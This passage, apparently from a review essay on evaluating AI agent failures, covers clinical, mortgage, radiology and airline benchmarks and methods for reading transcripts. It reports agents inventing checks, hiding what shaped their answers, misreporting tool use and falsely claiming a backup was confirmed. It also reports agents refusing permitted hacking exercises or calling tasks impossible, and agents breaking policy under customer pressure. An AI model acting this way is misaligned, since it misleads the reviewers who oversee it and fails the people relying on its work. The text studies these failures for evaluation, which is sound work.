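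Some of the other figures conflict. The reported correlation between the score and correctness is −0.21, but the average scores, 0.79 for right answers and 0.56 for wrong ones, imply a positive correlation of about 0.7. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the negative sign to the cut-off they used to separate the two classes. They also report a similarity of about 0.96 between the activity in repeated runs, which is hard to reconcile with calling most answers inconsistent. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the 81.6% is weak evidence of how the model will behave in use.

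Clinical audits offer a better test, because experts can say in advance which steps are unacceptable. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about real, anonymised hospital records. One type of question is whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record and either answers yes or no, or reports that data are missing or that the evidence is medically ambiguous.

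For each type of question, clinicians listed forbidden shortcuts, such as relying on an administrative code alone or treating the time a doctor ordered a scan as the time of the scan itself. GPT-5.5 then read each agent's report and action log and marked any violations, which Chatrath and colleagues call process defects. It gave credit for a method described in the report only if the log confirmed it, so agents got no credit for checks they had made up.

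The systems gave the correct verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. Counting only correct verdicts reached without a process defect lowered these scores by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and changed the systems' ranking. In the worst-affected system, about one in five correct verdicts involved a forbidden shortcut.

### The price of process defects

In a follow-up, *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much human review each system would need before an organisation could depend on it. The study used the same 16 systems and 750 cases, for a total of 12,000 runs.

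Each agent states how confident it is in its verdict. If its confidence is at or above a threshold, the organisation accepts the verdict, and otherwise a person reviews the case. The study assumes that reviewed cases turn out right 90% of the time, so that:

reliability = share accepted × success rate of accepted cases + share reviewed × 0.9

If an organisation accepts 70% of verdicts, and 82% of those are right, reliability is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.9, or about 84%. Chatrath and colleagues set each system's threshold using half of the cases, then used the other half to check whether the evidence was strong enough to show that the system met its reliability target.

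They did this first by counting any correct verdict as a success, then by counting only correct verdicts from runs without process defects. Such defects occurred in 21.9% of runs, and the stricter definition lowered the systems' success rates by 4.5 to 13.1 points. The average share of cases needing review, over a range of reliability targets, rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. The table shows how much review each of five systems needed for a target of 76%.

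| System | Right verdict | Right verdict, no defect | Review needed, defects ignored | Review needed, defects counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 70.9% | 21.3% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 69.6% | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 66.1% | 10.9% (missed target) | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 68.3% | 39.2% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.7% | 58.7% | 38.4% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash have almost the same success rate, but they are nearly ten points apart once defects are counted, and an organisation would have to review everything Gemini 3.6 Flash did. The three systems tied at 75.7% also differ once defects are counted, but by less than five points. Each figure is based on 375 cases, so part of that difference could be chance.

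These results don't show that process defects cause harm. The stricter definition adds a requirement, so the success rates could only fall, and the extra review follows from the lower rates. A correct verdict reached by a forbidden shortcut did no harm in the test. It might do harm in another hospital where scans often take place long after doctors order them, but neither study tested this.

GPT-5.5 had the lowest defect rate of the 16 systems, 12.7%, but it also judged the outputs and helped to set the reference verdicts. It may produce the fewest defects, or it may mark work that resembles its own too leniently. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, and people would need to check a sample of GPT-5.5's labels to find out how much this affects the results.

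### Why fabrication might forecast harm

An error does more damage when nobody notices it, and a fabricated justification can stop people noticing. Suppose agents E and F each fail 200 of 10,000 tasks. A reviewer catches 90% of failures when the agent describes its work truthfully, but only 30% when it falsely claims to have tested the result. E's reports are always true, so 20 of its failures get past the reviewer. F falsely claims a test in half of its failures, so 80 get past, 10 with a true report and 70 with a false one. If an agent failed twice as often as F but always reported truthfully, only 40 of its failures would get past.

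A fabrication can also hide how large an error is. If F wipes a database and falsely reports that it first confirmed there was a backup, the company may not look for the backup until it needs the data. By then, there may be no other way to recover it.

The argument depends on how reviewers work, because someone who reruns the tests will catch F's failures as often as E's, whatever F claims. The 30% in the example is made up, and none of the studies above measured how much a false report lowers a reviewer's chance of catching an error. The READY study leaves this effect out of its main results by assuming that reviewed cases come out right 90% of the time for every system. Chatrath and colleagues note that the true figure may vary with the cases that reach the reviewer.

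Their results do support one part of the argument, that how easily people can find a system's errors depends little on how many it makes. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict in 72.5% and 72.8% of cases. But Sonnet 5's stated confidence better distinguished its right verdicts from its wrong ones, so reaching 76% reliability required reviewing 29.6% of its cases, compared with 39.2% of GPT-5.4's. Across the 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation (−0.12) with how well stated confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones. The Gemini models reported 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases, which gives a reviewer little help in choosing which cases to check.

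### False alarms

A warning sign is of little use if it appears just as often when nothing is wrong. The READY figures allow a rough check for process defects. On average, 70.7% of verdicts were right, and 61.4% were right and free of defects, so about 9.3% were right despite a defect. Since 21.9% of all runs had a defect, about 43% of the runs with a defect still ended in the right verdict, compared with about 79% of the runs without one. (The average success rates come from half of the cases and the defect rate from all of them, but the split was random.)

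Process defects appeared in about 43% of wrong verdicts and 13% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of a little over 3. A defect is therefore useful evidence that a verdict is wrong, but the ratio is far below the factor of 20 in the earlier example of the agent that takes shortcuts. An evaluator who rejected every run with a defect would discard roughly one right verdict in eight and still accept more than half of the wrong ones.

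Even this ratio may overstate how well the method works. Some defects, such as claiming a cause that the record doesn't support, can themselves be the mistake that makes a verdict wrong. The ratio also relates defects to verdicts in the same run, whereas a forecast has to use failures in some runs to predict failures in others.

Success rates partly predict defects. The correlation between a system's accuracy and the number of points it lost to defects, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.64, so more accurate systems tended to lose fewer points. Reading for defects is still worthwhile because there are exceptions. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, lost 13 points, far more than its accuracy alone would have suggested.

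The evidence is thinner for false accounts and invented actions. The hint experiments show that models conceal influences on their answers, but they do not show that the models that conceal the most later cause the most harm. Misreported actions do reach users. For example, OpenAI found "calculator hacking", a kind of misreported tool use, in ChatGPT. But none of the studies above followed models after release to compare the damage. Researchers could start by attaching truthful reports to some wrong answers and invented reports to others, then counting how many errors human reviewers catch in each group.

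In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Evaluators can't run a hint experiment on reasoning that a model never writes down, though they can still check a claimed test run against the log.

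## Benchmarks that record how models fail

Evaluators can measure whether a failure recurs when the model repeats the task, and how much harm it would do, without seeing the model's reasoning. Four studies published in 2026 recorded one or both of these measurements for dozens of models. We can use their results to check whether either measurement adds information beyond the success rate.

### Bias and variance

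Statisticians split a predictor's average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. One model always answers 12, and another answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Both have a success rate of zero and a mean squared error of 4. The first model's error comes entirely from bias, while the second's comes entirely from variance because its average answer is right.

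Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define incoherence as variance's share of the total error:

incoherence = variance / error

Incoherence is 0 when every error repeats exactly and 1 when the errors cancel out on average. Hägele and colleagues measure variance by keeping the model fixed and giving it the same question at least 30 times, whereas textbooks usually use the term for how much a predictor changes when it is retrained.

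One of their benchmarks is SWE-bench, a set of real software problems with unit tests that check the model's code. Suppose agents G and H attempt a problem with ten unit tests, and each passes 90% of them on average. G always passes the same nine and fails the tenth, so its error has no variance and its incoherence is 0. H passes each test nine times in ten. Its error of 0.1 on each test is the sum of a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09. Variance makes up 90% of that error, so H's incoherence is 0.9.

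On SWE-bench, incoherence depends only on how often each unit test passes, not on what the failing code did. It is a more detailed use of success rates, much like comparing pass@k with pass^k. On multiple-choice questions, it also depends on which wrong answers the model picks. With squared errors, a model that always picks the same wrong option has an incoherence of 0, and one that spreads its answers evenly over three wrong options has an incoherence of one-third. For these questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on the logarithms of the model's probabilities for each option, but they report that the different versions gave similar results.

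### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. Besides SWE-bench, they used GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and questions about risky attitudes such as a wish to survive. They sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned or how many actions the models took, and found that errors became less consistent as either increased.

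Models tend to reason for longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. For each GPQA question, they split the attempts at the median reasoning length, and for each SWE-bench problem, at the median number of actions. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although both halves had similar average scores.

The effect of model size was mixed. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, incoherence on easy MMLU questions fell as the models grew. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small transformers learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning the models improved more at aiming for the right point than at following a steady path to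 it.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures at long tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics have published two main objections.

Critics object that the technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the everyday one. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 has an incoherence of 0.999, although it makes almost no errors. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an incoherence of 0. Neither figure measures whether a model can pursue a goal steadily over a long task, which is what most people would understand by coherence. The critics also argue that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones.

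In reply, one of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and said the study covers only whether errors agree across repeated attempts. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and call its relationship with model intelligence inconsistent. They still defend their conclusion about safety, because bad behaviour that varies from run to run is, they argue, less likely to form a sustained plan. They make an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake, which would cause systematic errors.

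They also point out that in two of three settings, the more intelligent systems were more incoherent. But one of those settings was a survey in which people ranked models, animals and organisations by intelligence and coherence, so it recorded opinions rather than errors.

The other objection is to comparing attempts at the same question. A short argument may only be able to reach one or two of the answer options, whereas a long one could reach any of them. Longer attempts would then give more scattered answers because of how the question is built, whichever model answered. The published results fit this explanation and the one Hägele and colleagues prefer equally well.

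Deliberately varying the length of reasoning would help to show whether long reasoning causes incoherent errors or only accompanies them. Hägele and colleagues came close to this when they raised the models' reasoning budgets, a setting that developers offer. Accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4, so length itself probably doesn't make errors incoherent. An unusually long attempt may instead be a symptom of reasoning that has gone wrong, and a deployer could use length as an easily measured signal to check the result.

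### Errors that return on a second mortgage file

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as assistants to mortgage officers. Many errors returned when the documents changed, so random error explains only some of the failures. Each of the 188 cases contains an artificial bank statement, a loan application and a question, such as which deposits count as large. The cases form pairs that share a question and an intended type of answer but have different documents.

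Toles and colleagues measure repetition with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(second version wrong, given that the first was wrong) / P(second version wrong, given that the first was right)

Over three trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 129 errors in 282 pairs. The published percentages imply that it got both versions wrong in 49 pairs and one version wrong in 31. It therefore got the other version wrong for 98 of the 129 errors (76.0%), compared with 31 of the 435 correct answers (7.1%). The ratio of these rates is 10.7, whereas a ratio of 1 would mean that an error on one version has no bearing on the other. If the errors had been independent, only about 15 pairs would have had errors on both versions.

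The table gives the figures for four of the models. The ratios for the other three fall between 4.3 and 5.6.

| Model | Cases wrong | Other version wrong after an error | Other version wrong after a correct answer | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.9% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.2% | 67.2% | 9.9% | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.6% | 86.1% | 13.1% | 6.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 67.7% | 86.4% | 28.6% | 3.0 |

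Errors by Claude and Mistral returned more often than Gemini's, despite Gemini's high ratio. Claude and Mistral also failed more often after a correct answer, which lowers their ratios. A deployer who wants to know whether an observed error will recur should look at the second column of percentages as well as the ratio.

Toles and colleagues conclude that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance. On its own, the ratio shows only that failures are concentrated on particular questions, not that the model makes the same mistake each time. Suppose a model answered 30% of the questions with weighted guesses that were wrong 76% of the time, and always got the rest right. Its ratio would also be 10.7, although it held no fixed belief about any question.

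Reading the failures fills part of this gap. Toles and colleagues read all 36 of Gemini's wrong answers to questions that asked for a list of transactions. In 12, Gemini misclassified a transaction, for example by counting a personal loan as a "buy now, pay later" purchase. In 10, it failed to match amounts properly, and in 8 it lacked knowledge of the field. In one of those 8, it assumed that every wire transfer is international, which could mislead it on any file that contains a domestic one.

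When the researchers gave the models an official underwriting guide to supply missing knowledge, accuracy stayed the same or fell, probably because the guide deals mostly with procedures and not with borderline transactions. The researchers had more success using a pattern in Gemini's errors. The model often listed transactions that didn't belong but never left out one that did. They had it rate each transaction from 1 to 5 and kept only those rated 5, which raised its overall F1 score from 80.8% to 83.6%. The same method helped five of the other six models.

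These results are compatible with Hägele and colleagues' finding that the random share of errors grows as tasks get longer. The mortgage tasks are fairly short, averaging 34 transactions per statement, and the standard prompt told the models not to write out their reasoning. Toles and colleagues did not test whether errors are less repeatable on longer files.

### The hazards of random and systematic errors

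Suppose agents G and H check mortgage files, and each gets 1% of them wrong. G fails on every file with a deposit from a co-borrower, which is one file in 100, while H fails at random. A lender could run every file twice and send any disagreement to a person. This would catch nearly all of H's errors, because both runs would be wrong on only about one file in 10,000. It would catch none of G's, because G would make the same error on both runs. But once somebody notices G's pattern, the lender can send all files with co-borrower deposits to a person. The lender can't write a rule like that for H, because its errors are random.

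Predicting how often each agent will fail also requires different information. H should fail on about 1% of files at any lender, so its success rate is a good predictor. G would fail on 20% of files at a lender where a fifth of applicants have co-borrower deposits, but the lender can predict that only if it knows what G's failures have in common. Failure content is therefore most useful for predicting systematic errors, while for random errors it mainly helps to show how much harm each one does.

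Systematic errors can also affect the same people every time. Toles and colleagues added deposits from people with English and non-English names to bank statements, then asked models which deposits could be foreign in origin. Gemini, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged all 120 deposits whose sender's name was in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. Gemini flagged no deposits from English names, and none from the Arabic names when the researchers wrote them in Latin letters. A customer who receives money from relatives whose names are written in these scripts could face the same extra checks at every lender that uses one of these models.

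Random errors are harder to contain when an action takes effect at once. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias did not change. An agent can't average 32 attempts at cleaning up a live database, because the first bad attempt may destroy the data.

### Reliability and rule violations

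For a deployer, the severity of an error matters as much as whether it repeats. As described earlier, Rabanser and colleagues measure risk as the rate of rule violations multiplied by their average severity. This is part of a larger set of twelve metrics, in four groups:

- Four metrics of consistency cover whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same.
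- Three metrics of robustness cover how well an agent copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Three metrics of predictability compare an agent's stated confidence with its actual success.
- Two metrics of safety cover the share of tasks without a violation and the severity of the violations that do occur.

The outcome consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails. With five runs, one failure lowers the score to 0.36, and two lower it to 0.04.

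Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and the 26 airline tasks in *τ-bench* that remained after faulty ones were removed. They ran each task five times under normal conditions and then again with the disturbances.

Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, moderately on *τ-bench* and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled faulty tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction.

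Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from how the overall score is averaged. Most models already scored close to the maximum for handling faulty tools and changed formats, so those scores had little room to rise. The weak results for consistency are better evidence that accuracy and reliability can develop separately.

Safety improved much more than the overall score. Recent models broke the rules in *τ-bench* far less often than older ones, and each developer's most capable models had the best compliance scores. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and severe violations were rare. A deployer who chose a recent, accurate model would probably have got one with few violations too.

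This finding is a limited guide to rare disasters. Each model ran 26 tasks five times, for a total of only 130 runs. By the rule of three, a model with no severe violations in 130 independent runs could still commit them in about 2.3% of runs, and repeated runs of the same task are not independent. The finding also relies on a single older model, GPT-4o, to judge all the violations and their severity.

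On Rabanser and colleagues' safety scale, an agent that behaves perfectly on 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe on the other 1% would score 0.99. Including the safety score would raise almost any agent's overall score, so the researchers leave it out and treat safety as a hard constraint that good results elsewhere can't offset.

They also argue that their metrics could have given early warning of three real incidents. But they matched the metrics to the incidents afterward and did not test the systems involved beforehand, so the argument shows only that the metrics cover the right kinds of failure.

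### Dangerous answers in radiology

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report a much larger comparison of models in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They built RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. Before any model answered, a radiologist marked every option that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on it. A high-risk error is a wrong answer that selects one of these options.

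The study tested 34 models with freely available weights, from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, under six conditions. It also counted confident dangerous errors, in which a model chose a risky wrong option and gave much the same answer when asked again. In the table, the share of wrong answers that were high-risk is calculated from the published averages.

| What the models received with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk share of wrong answers | Confident dangerous errors |
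|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% | 8.0% |
| A radiologist's summary supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% | 1.6% |
| The same summary with a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% | 2.3% |
| Text from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 41% | 6.0% |

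Accuracy was a good guide to high-risk errors in most of these comparisons, despite the paper's title. The high-risk share of wrong answers stayed between 40% and 47%. Assuming a share of 44%, a reader could have estimated the rate of high-risk errors from accuracy alone to within one percentage point in every condition. Roughly 43% of all the wrong options were labeled high-risk, so the models' mistakes were about as likely to be high-risk as wrong answers picked at random.

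The distracting sentence, for example, increased high-risk errors mostly by increasing errors of all kinds. Wind and colleagues stress that high-risk errors rose by about a third while accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. But that drop in accuracy means the share of wrong answers rose from 5.9% to 7.5%, a 27% increase, so very little of the rise in high-risk errors came from a change in the kind of errors made.

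The multi-step search was 2.1 points more accurate than the single search, but it also raised the rate of high-risk errors by 0.7 points, or between one and two questions out of 200. The rise in confident dangerous errors, from 5.7% to 8.0%, is more worrying. A hospital that chose between the two by accuracy alone would have picked the search that produced more of these errors.

The high-risk errors were concentrated in a few questions. When the models received only the questions, more than half of them made a high-risk error on each of 15 questions. The published counts imply that these questions, 7.5% of the test, accounted for about 46% of all high-risk errors but only about 23% of wrong answers. Picking the worst 15 of 200 questions would show some clustering even if errors fell at random. But on the worst question, all 34 models were wrong and 33 made a high-risk error, which chance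 can't explain. An error in the answer key might explain it, so the key is worth checking.

Most of these errors were systematic in the sense used earlier, and a doctor who asked again or consulted another model would often have received the same dangerous answer. Wind and colleagues scored the stability of repeated answers, with 100% meaning that the answer never changed. When models received only the question, average stability was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers changed accuracy and the rate of high-risk errors by less than one point on average in each condition. Voting among three different models helped little more, since all three chose the same wrong option on about 6% of questions.

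The severity labels are less reliable than the accuracy figures. A second radiologist labelled all the options independently and agreed with the first on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels, mostly because the second counted more options as high-risk. The true share of dangerous errors may be higher than the table shows. Evaluators are likely to disagree in the same way about an agent's actions as these specialists did about written answers.

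### Whether severity moves with accuracy

In both the airline and the radiology tests, severe failures mostly became rarer as accuracy rose. Once someone has estimated what share of failures are severe, the success rate can give a reasonable forecast of how many severe failures of this kind to expect. It would be less reliable for forecasting confident errors, which in one comparison rose along with accuracy. Neither test included anything as destructive as wiping a company's database, so the pattern may not hold for catastrophes.

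None of the four studies observed harm in deployment. A risky answer about a scan harms a patient only if a doctor acts on it, and a wrong refund may cost an airline nothing if a clerk notices it in time. The severity figures are a radiologist's or a language model's judgments of what a failure could do. They may be accurate, but nobody in these studies checked them against actual injuries, losses or complaints.

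The radiology results allow a small test of whether severity in one setting predicts severity in another. Wind and colleagues combined models into four groups of three that answered by majority vote. Without documents, a group of mid-sized models and a group of very large ones were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 85.5%, but the mid-sized group made 9 high-risk errors and the large group made 15. The other two groups were both 80.0% accurate. The one made up entirely of Qwen3 models made 16 high-risk errors, and the one that mixed developers and sizes made 19.

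Both differences reversed when the groups answered the same questions with text from a single search, which suggests that they didn't reflect a lasting tendency. The mid-sized group made 11 high-risk errors and the large group 10, while the Qwen3 group made 13 and the mixed group 10. In both pairs, the group with fewer high-risk errors was now also more accurate. The numbers are small and some groups share members, so chance could explain all of this. But a deployer who had used the first set of high-risk errors to choose between equally accurate groups would both times have chosen the one that made slightly more high-risk errors with search.

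## What reading transcripts adds to scores

In the radiology test, a specialist could mark the dangerous answers before any model was tested. An agent can do almost anything its tools allow, so nobody can list all its dangerous actions beforehand. Evaluators discover some of these actions only by reading transcripts, which can run to hundreds of messages each. They then have to count how often each action occurs, because a striking transcript may be a fluke.

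### From reading to counting

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out a procedure for this kind of error analysis, and Kirgis and colleagues give advice on the statistics. Combined, their recommendations look like this:

1. Sample some transcripts. Include successes as well as failures, and oddities such as a success in suspiciously few steps.
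2. Read them and note what went wrong in plain words, without a fixed list of categories.
3. Group the notes into kinds of failure.
4. Write a rubric, which is a set of rules for deciding whether a transcript contains each kind of failure, with examples of what counts and what doesn't.
5. Have people label a set of transcripts that nobody used to write the rubric.
6. Have a language model label the same set using the same rubric, and measure how well its labels match the people's.
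7. Let the model label every transcript, then compare how common each kind of failure is in successful and failed runs.

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the procedure with agents that scored unexpectedly low on hacking exercises. In some of the worst runs, agents had declined to take steps they called "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed some refusals because models refuse in many ways. The researchers therefore wrote a rubric with four grades, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. An automated grader's labels matched a researcher's on 99.0% of 400 transcripts.

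The comparison also showed that the rubric didn't cover models that gave up and claimed the exercise was impossible, as some had. The researchers added this to the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the grader again on the same transcripts. A grader tends to look better on transcripts that its designers have used to correct it, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend fresh ones for the final check. Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise. It would be much harder to agree on whether agent D was taking a shortcut when it wiped the database.

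Automated labels need the most checking when the failure is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain a destructive action, and a grader catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 109 transcripts, about 100 of them false alarms. A person can read 109 transcripts and discard the false alarms, so Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators looking for rare incidents to focus on missing as few as possible.

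The tenth destructive action is among the 9,891 unflagged transcripts, and reading 300 of them at random would give about a 3% chance of finding it. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding artificial examples when a category is rare, but a grader that detects artificial deletions may still miss real ones.

The comparison in step 7 stops evaluators from blaming failures on something that agents do just as often when they succeed. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs fail, and the agent repeats steps in 180 of the failures and 720 of the 800 successes. Repetition occurs in 90% of both groups, so it doesn't distinguish failures from successes. But if the agent stopped early in 60 failures and 40 successes, 60% of the runs with an early stop would have failed, compared with about 16% of the others, for a risk ratio of nearly 4.

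Researchers who read only failed runs can't tell whether a problem is more common in those runs than in successful ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists ways that groups of agents miscommunicate and suggests using the list to detect failures early. The list comes from runs that ended in a wrong answer, and the paper acknowledges that it may not capture problems in correct runs. Some of the listed problems may be just as common when the group gets the answer right.

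The open problems that Dubois and colleagues list for the field include which patterns in transcripts predict the outcomes people care about, and how early in a transcript these patterns appear.

### Agreement on what went wrong

Evaluators can also start from an existing list of failures. MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, covers systems in which several agents divide up the work. Its developers built it from transcripts of seven such systems, and it has 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

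- Failures of system design include repeating steps, losing the history of the conversation and not knowing when to stop.
- Failures between agents include drifting off the task, not asking for clarification and taking an action that doesn't match the reasoning before it.
- Failures of verification include stopping too soon and declaring success after a poor check.

A list like this is useful only if different readers apply it in the same way. The raw share of matching labels can mislead, because two people who each mark 10% of transcripts at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

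kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 91% of transcripts and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

MAST's developers reported high agreement between annotators, with a kappa of 0.88. They achieved this by having annotators compare labels and refine the definitions over several rounds, so newcomers might agree less. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of agents that solve puzzles together, four experts judged whether agents had confirmed facts before relying on them. Their agreement was only 0.398 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. When agreement is that low, an apparent difference between two models may depend on who read the transcripts.

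Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, used MAST to label 310 transcripts of agents diagnosing faults in computer systems. The table compares the three models they tested. The score is the average share of the correct causes that the agent found.

| Model | Score | Kinds of failure per failed run | Runs in which the agent lost the conversation history |
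|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | 24% |

Counting the kinds of failure ranked the models in the same order as their scores, but labelling the failures was more useful for choosing repairs. Kimi K2 often stopped too soon or failed to detect that it had finished, so Sebin and colleagues recommend software that controls when it stops. For GPT-OSS-120B, they recommend better management of what the model keeps in its context. They did not report trying either repair on these models.

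The study also shows how hard it is to identify the failures that matter. Kimi K2 repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs, and it often makes sense to recheck a system when looking for a fault. Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure, but also list it among the flaws that agents recover from.

Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs reportedly showed a "52 percent increase" in incorrect verification compared with its successful runs. If this means incorrect verification was 1.52 times as common, finding it in a run is weak evidence that the run failed, enough to raise a 25% chance of failure to about 34%. If it means an increase of 52 percentage points, the evidence is much stronger.

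### Faulty tasks in an airline benchmark

Reading transcripts can also show that the test was at fault. Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline part of *τ-bench*, in which an agent must follow company policy while dealing with a simulated customer. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether the failing grades were justified, and checked every task themselves.

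They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. An agent could pass these tasks only by breaking the policy. Another eight had ambiguous instructions. The remaining eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one of these, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

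Removing the faulty tasks, which made up half of the benchmark, raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. The models must have averaged about 1.6% on those tasks, which is why the score nearly doubled.

The corrected 40.0% could still be too high, because the rubric for the automated search excluded runs that had passed. The search could therefore find undeserved failures but not undeserved passes. The benchmark allows at least one kind of undeserved pass, since its grader doesn't detect when an agent skips a required confirmation.

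Other reviewers agreed only moderately with Kirgis and colleagues. Researchers at Amazon had independently checked the same 50 tasks. The table compares the judgments of the Amazon researchers and the two models with those of Kirgis and colleagues. The kappa values are calculated from the published counts.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged as faulty | Agreement with Kirgis and colleagues | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
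| Amazon researchers | 24 | 82% | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 80% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 72% | 0.44 |

Both models flagged nearly all of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered flawed, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 that they considered sound, and Sonnet 4.5 flagged nine of the sound tasks. An evaluator who relied on GPT-5 alone would have thrown out 70% of the benchmark.

### Agents that give in to customers

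Kirgis and colleagues then examined how the agents handled customers who push for exceptions. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press for something the policy forbade. They used a language model to search for runs in which the agent granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade after coming under pressure.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that some models that look capable on this benchmark would probably do catastrophically worse with real customers, who soon learn how to get a model to break the policy.

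The conclusion is plausible but has not been checked against any deployment. The comparison is also small, with 13 tasks and five attempts at each, or 65 runs per model. A fourfold gap might be chance if it means eight violations against two, but not if it means 40 against 10. Even if the gap is real, a simulated customer may be easier or harder to resist than a real one who wants a refund.

The finding supports the weak claim described at the start, that the content of failures provides information that the success rate doesn't. Giving a customer an improper refund and misreading a flight date each count as one failed task, but only the first is likely to become more common once customers discover that arguing can get them a refund.

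### Objections to reading transcripts

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to reading transcripts, including that evaluators should build better benchmarks instead. They reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. The airline study partly supports both sides. Careful design could have prevented a database error, and once someone has repaired the task, nobody needs to read transcripts to find that error again. But the benchmark had been in use since 2024 with half of its tasks faulty, and reading transcripts helped expose the faults.

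The persuasion result partly supports the objection that only outcomes matter and that evaluators can test separately for dangerous behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues found the gap by concentrating on tasks with pushy customers, which is close to running a separate test. But someone has to suspect that persuasion is a problem before designing a test for it, and such suspicions often come from reading transcripts.

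The third objection is that automated reading suffers from the same problems as automated testing. The grader is itself a language model that may be wrong and needs evaluating, and the money might be better spent on extra test runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. They also argue that reading transcripts costs less than extra runs, because the grader reads each transcript a few times while an agent must process its growing history at every step.

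Published costs suggest the expense is manageable. The UK AI Security Institute paid about £30 to have GPT-4.1 check 90 long transcripts for one type of statement. Checking all 6,390 transcripts in its study at that price would have cost about £2,100 per type. The objection about accuracy is stronger, given GPT-5's 12 false alarms, and is why the procedure includes human labels.

### A model that refused to try

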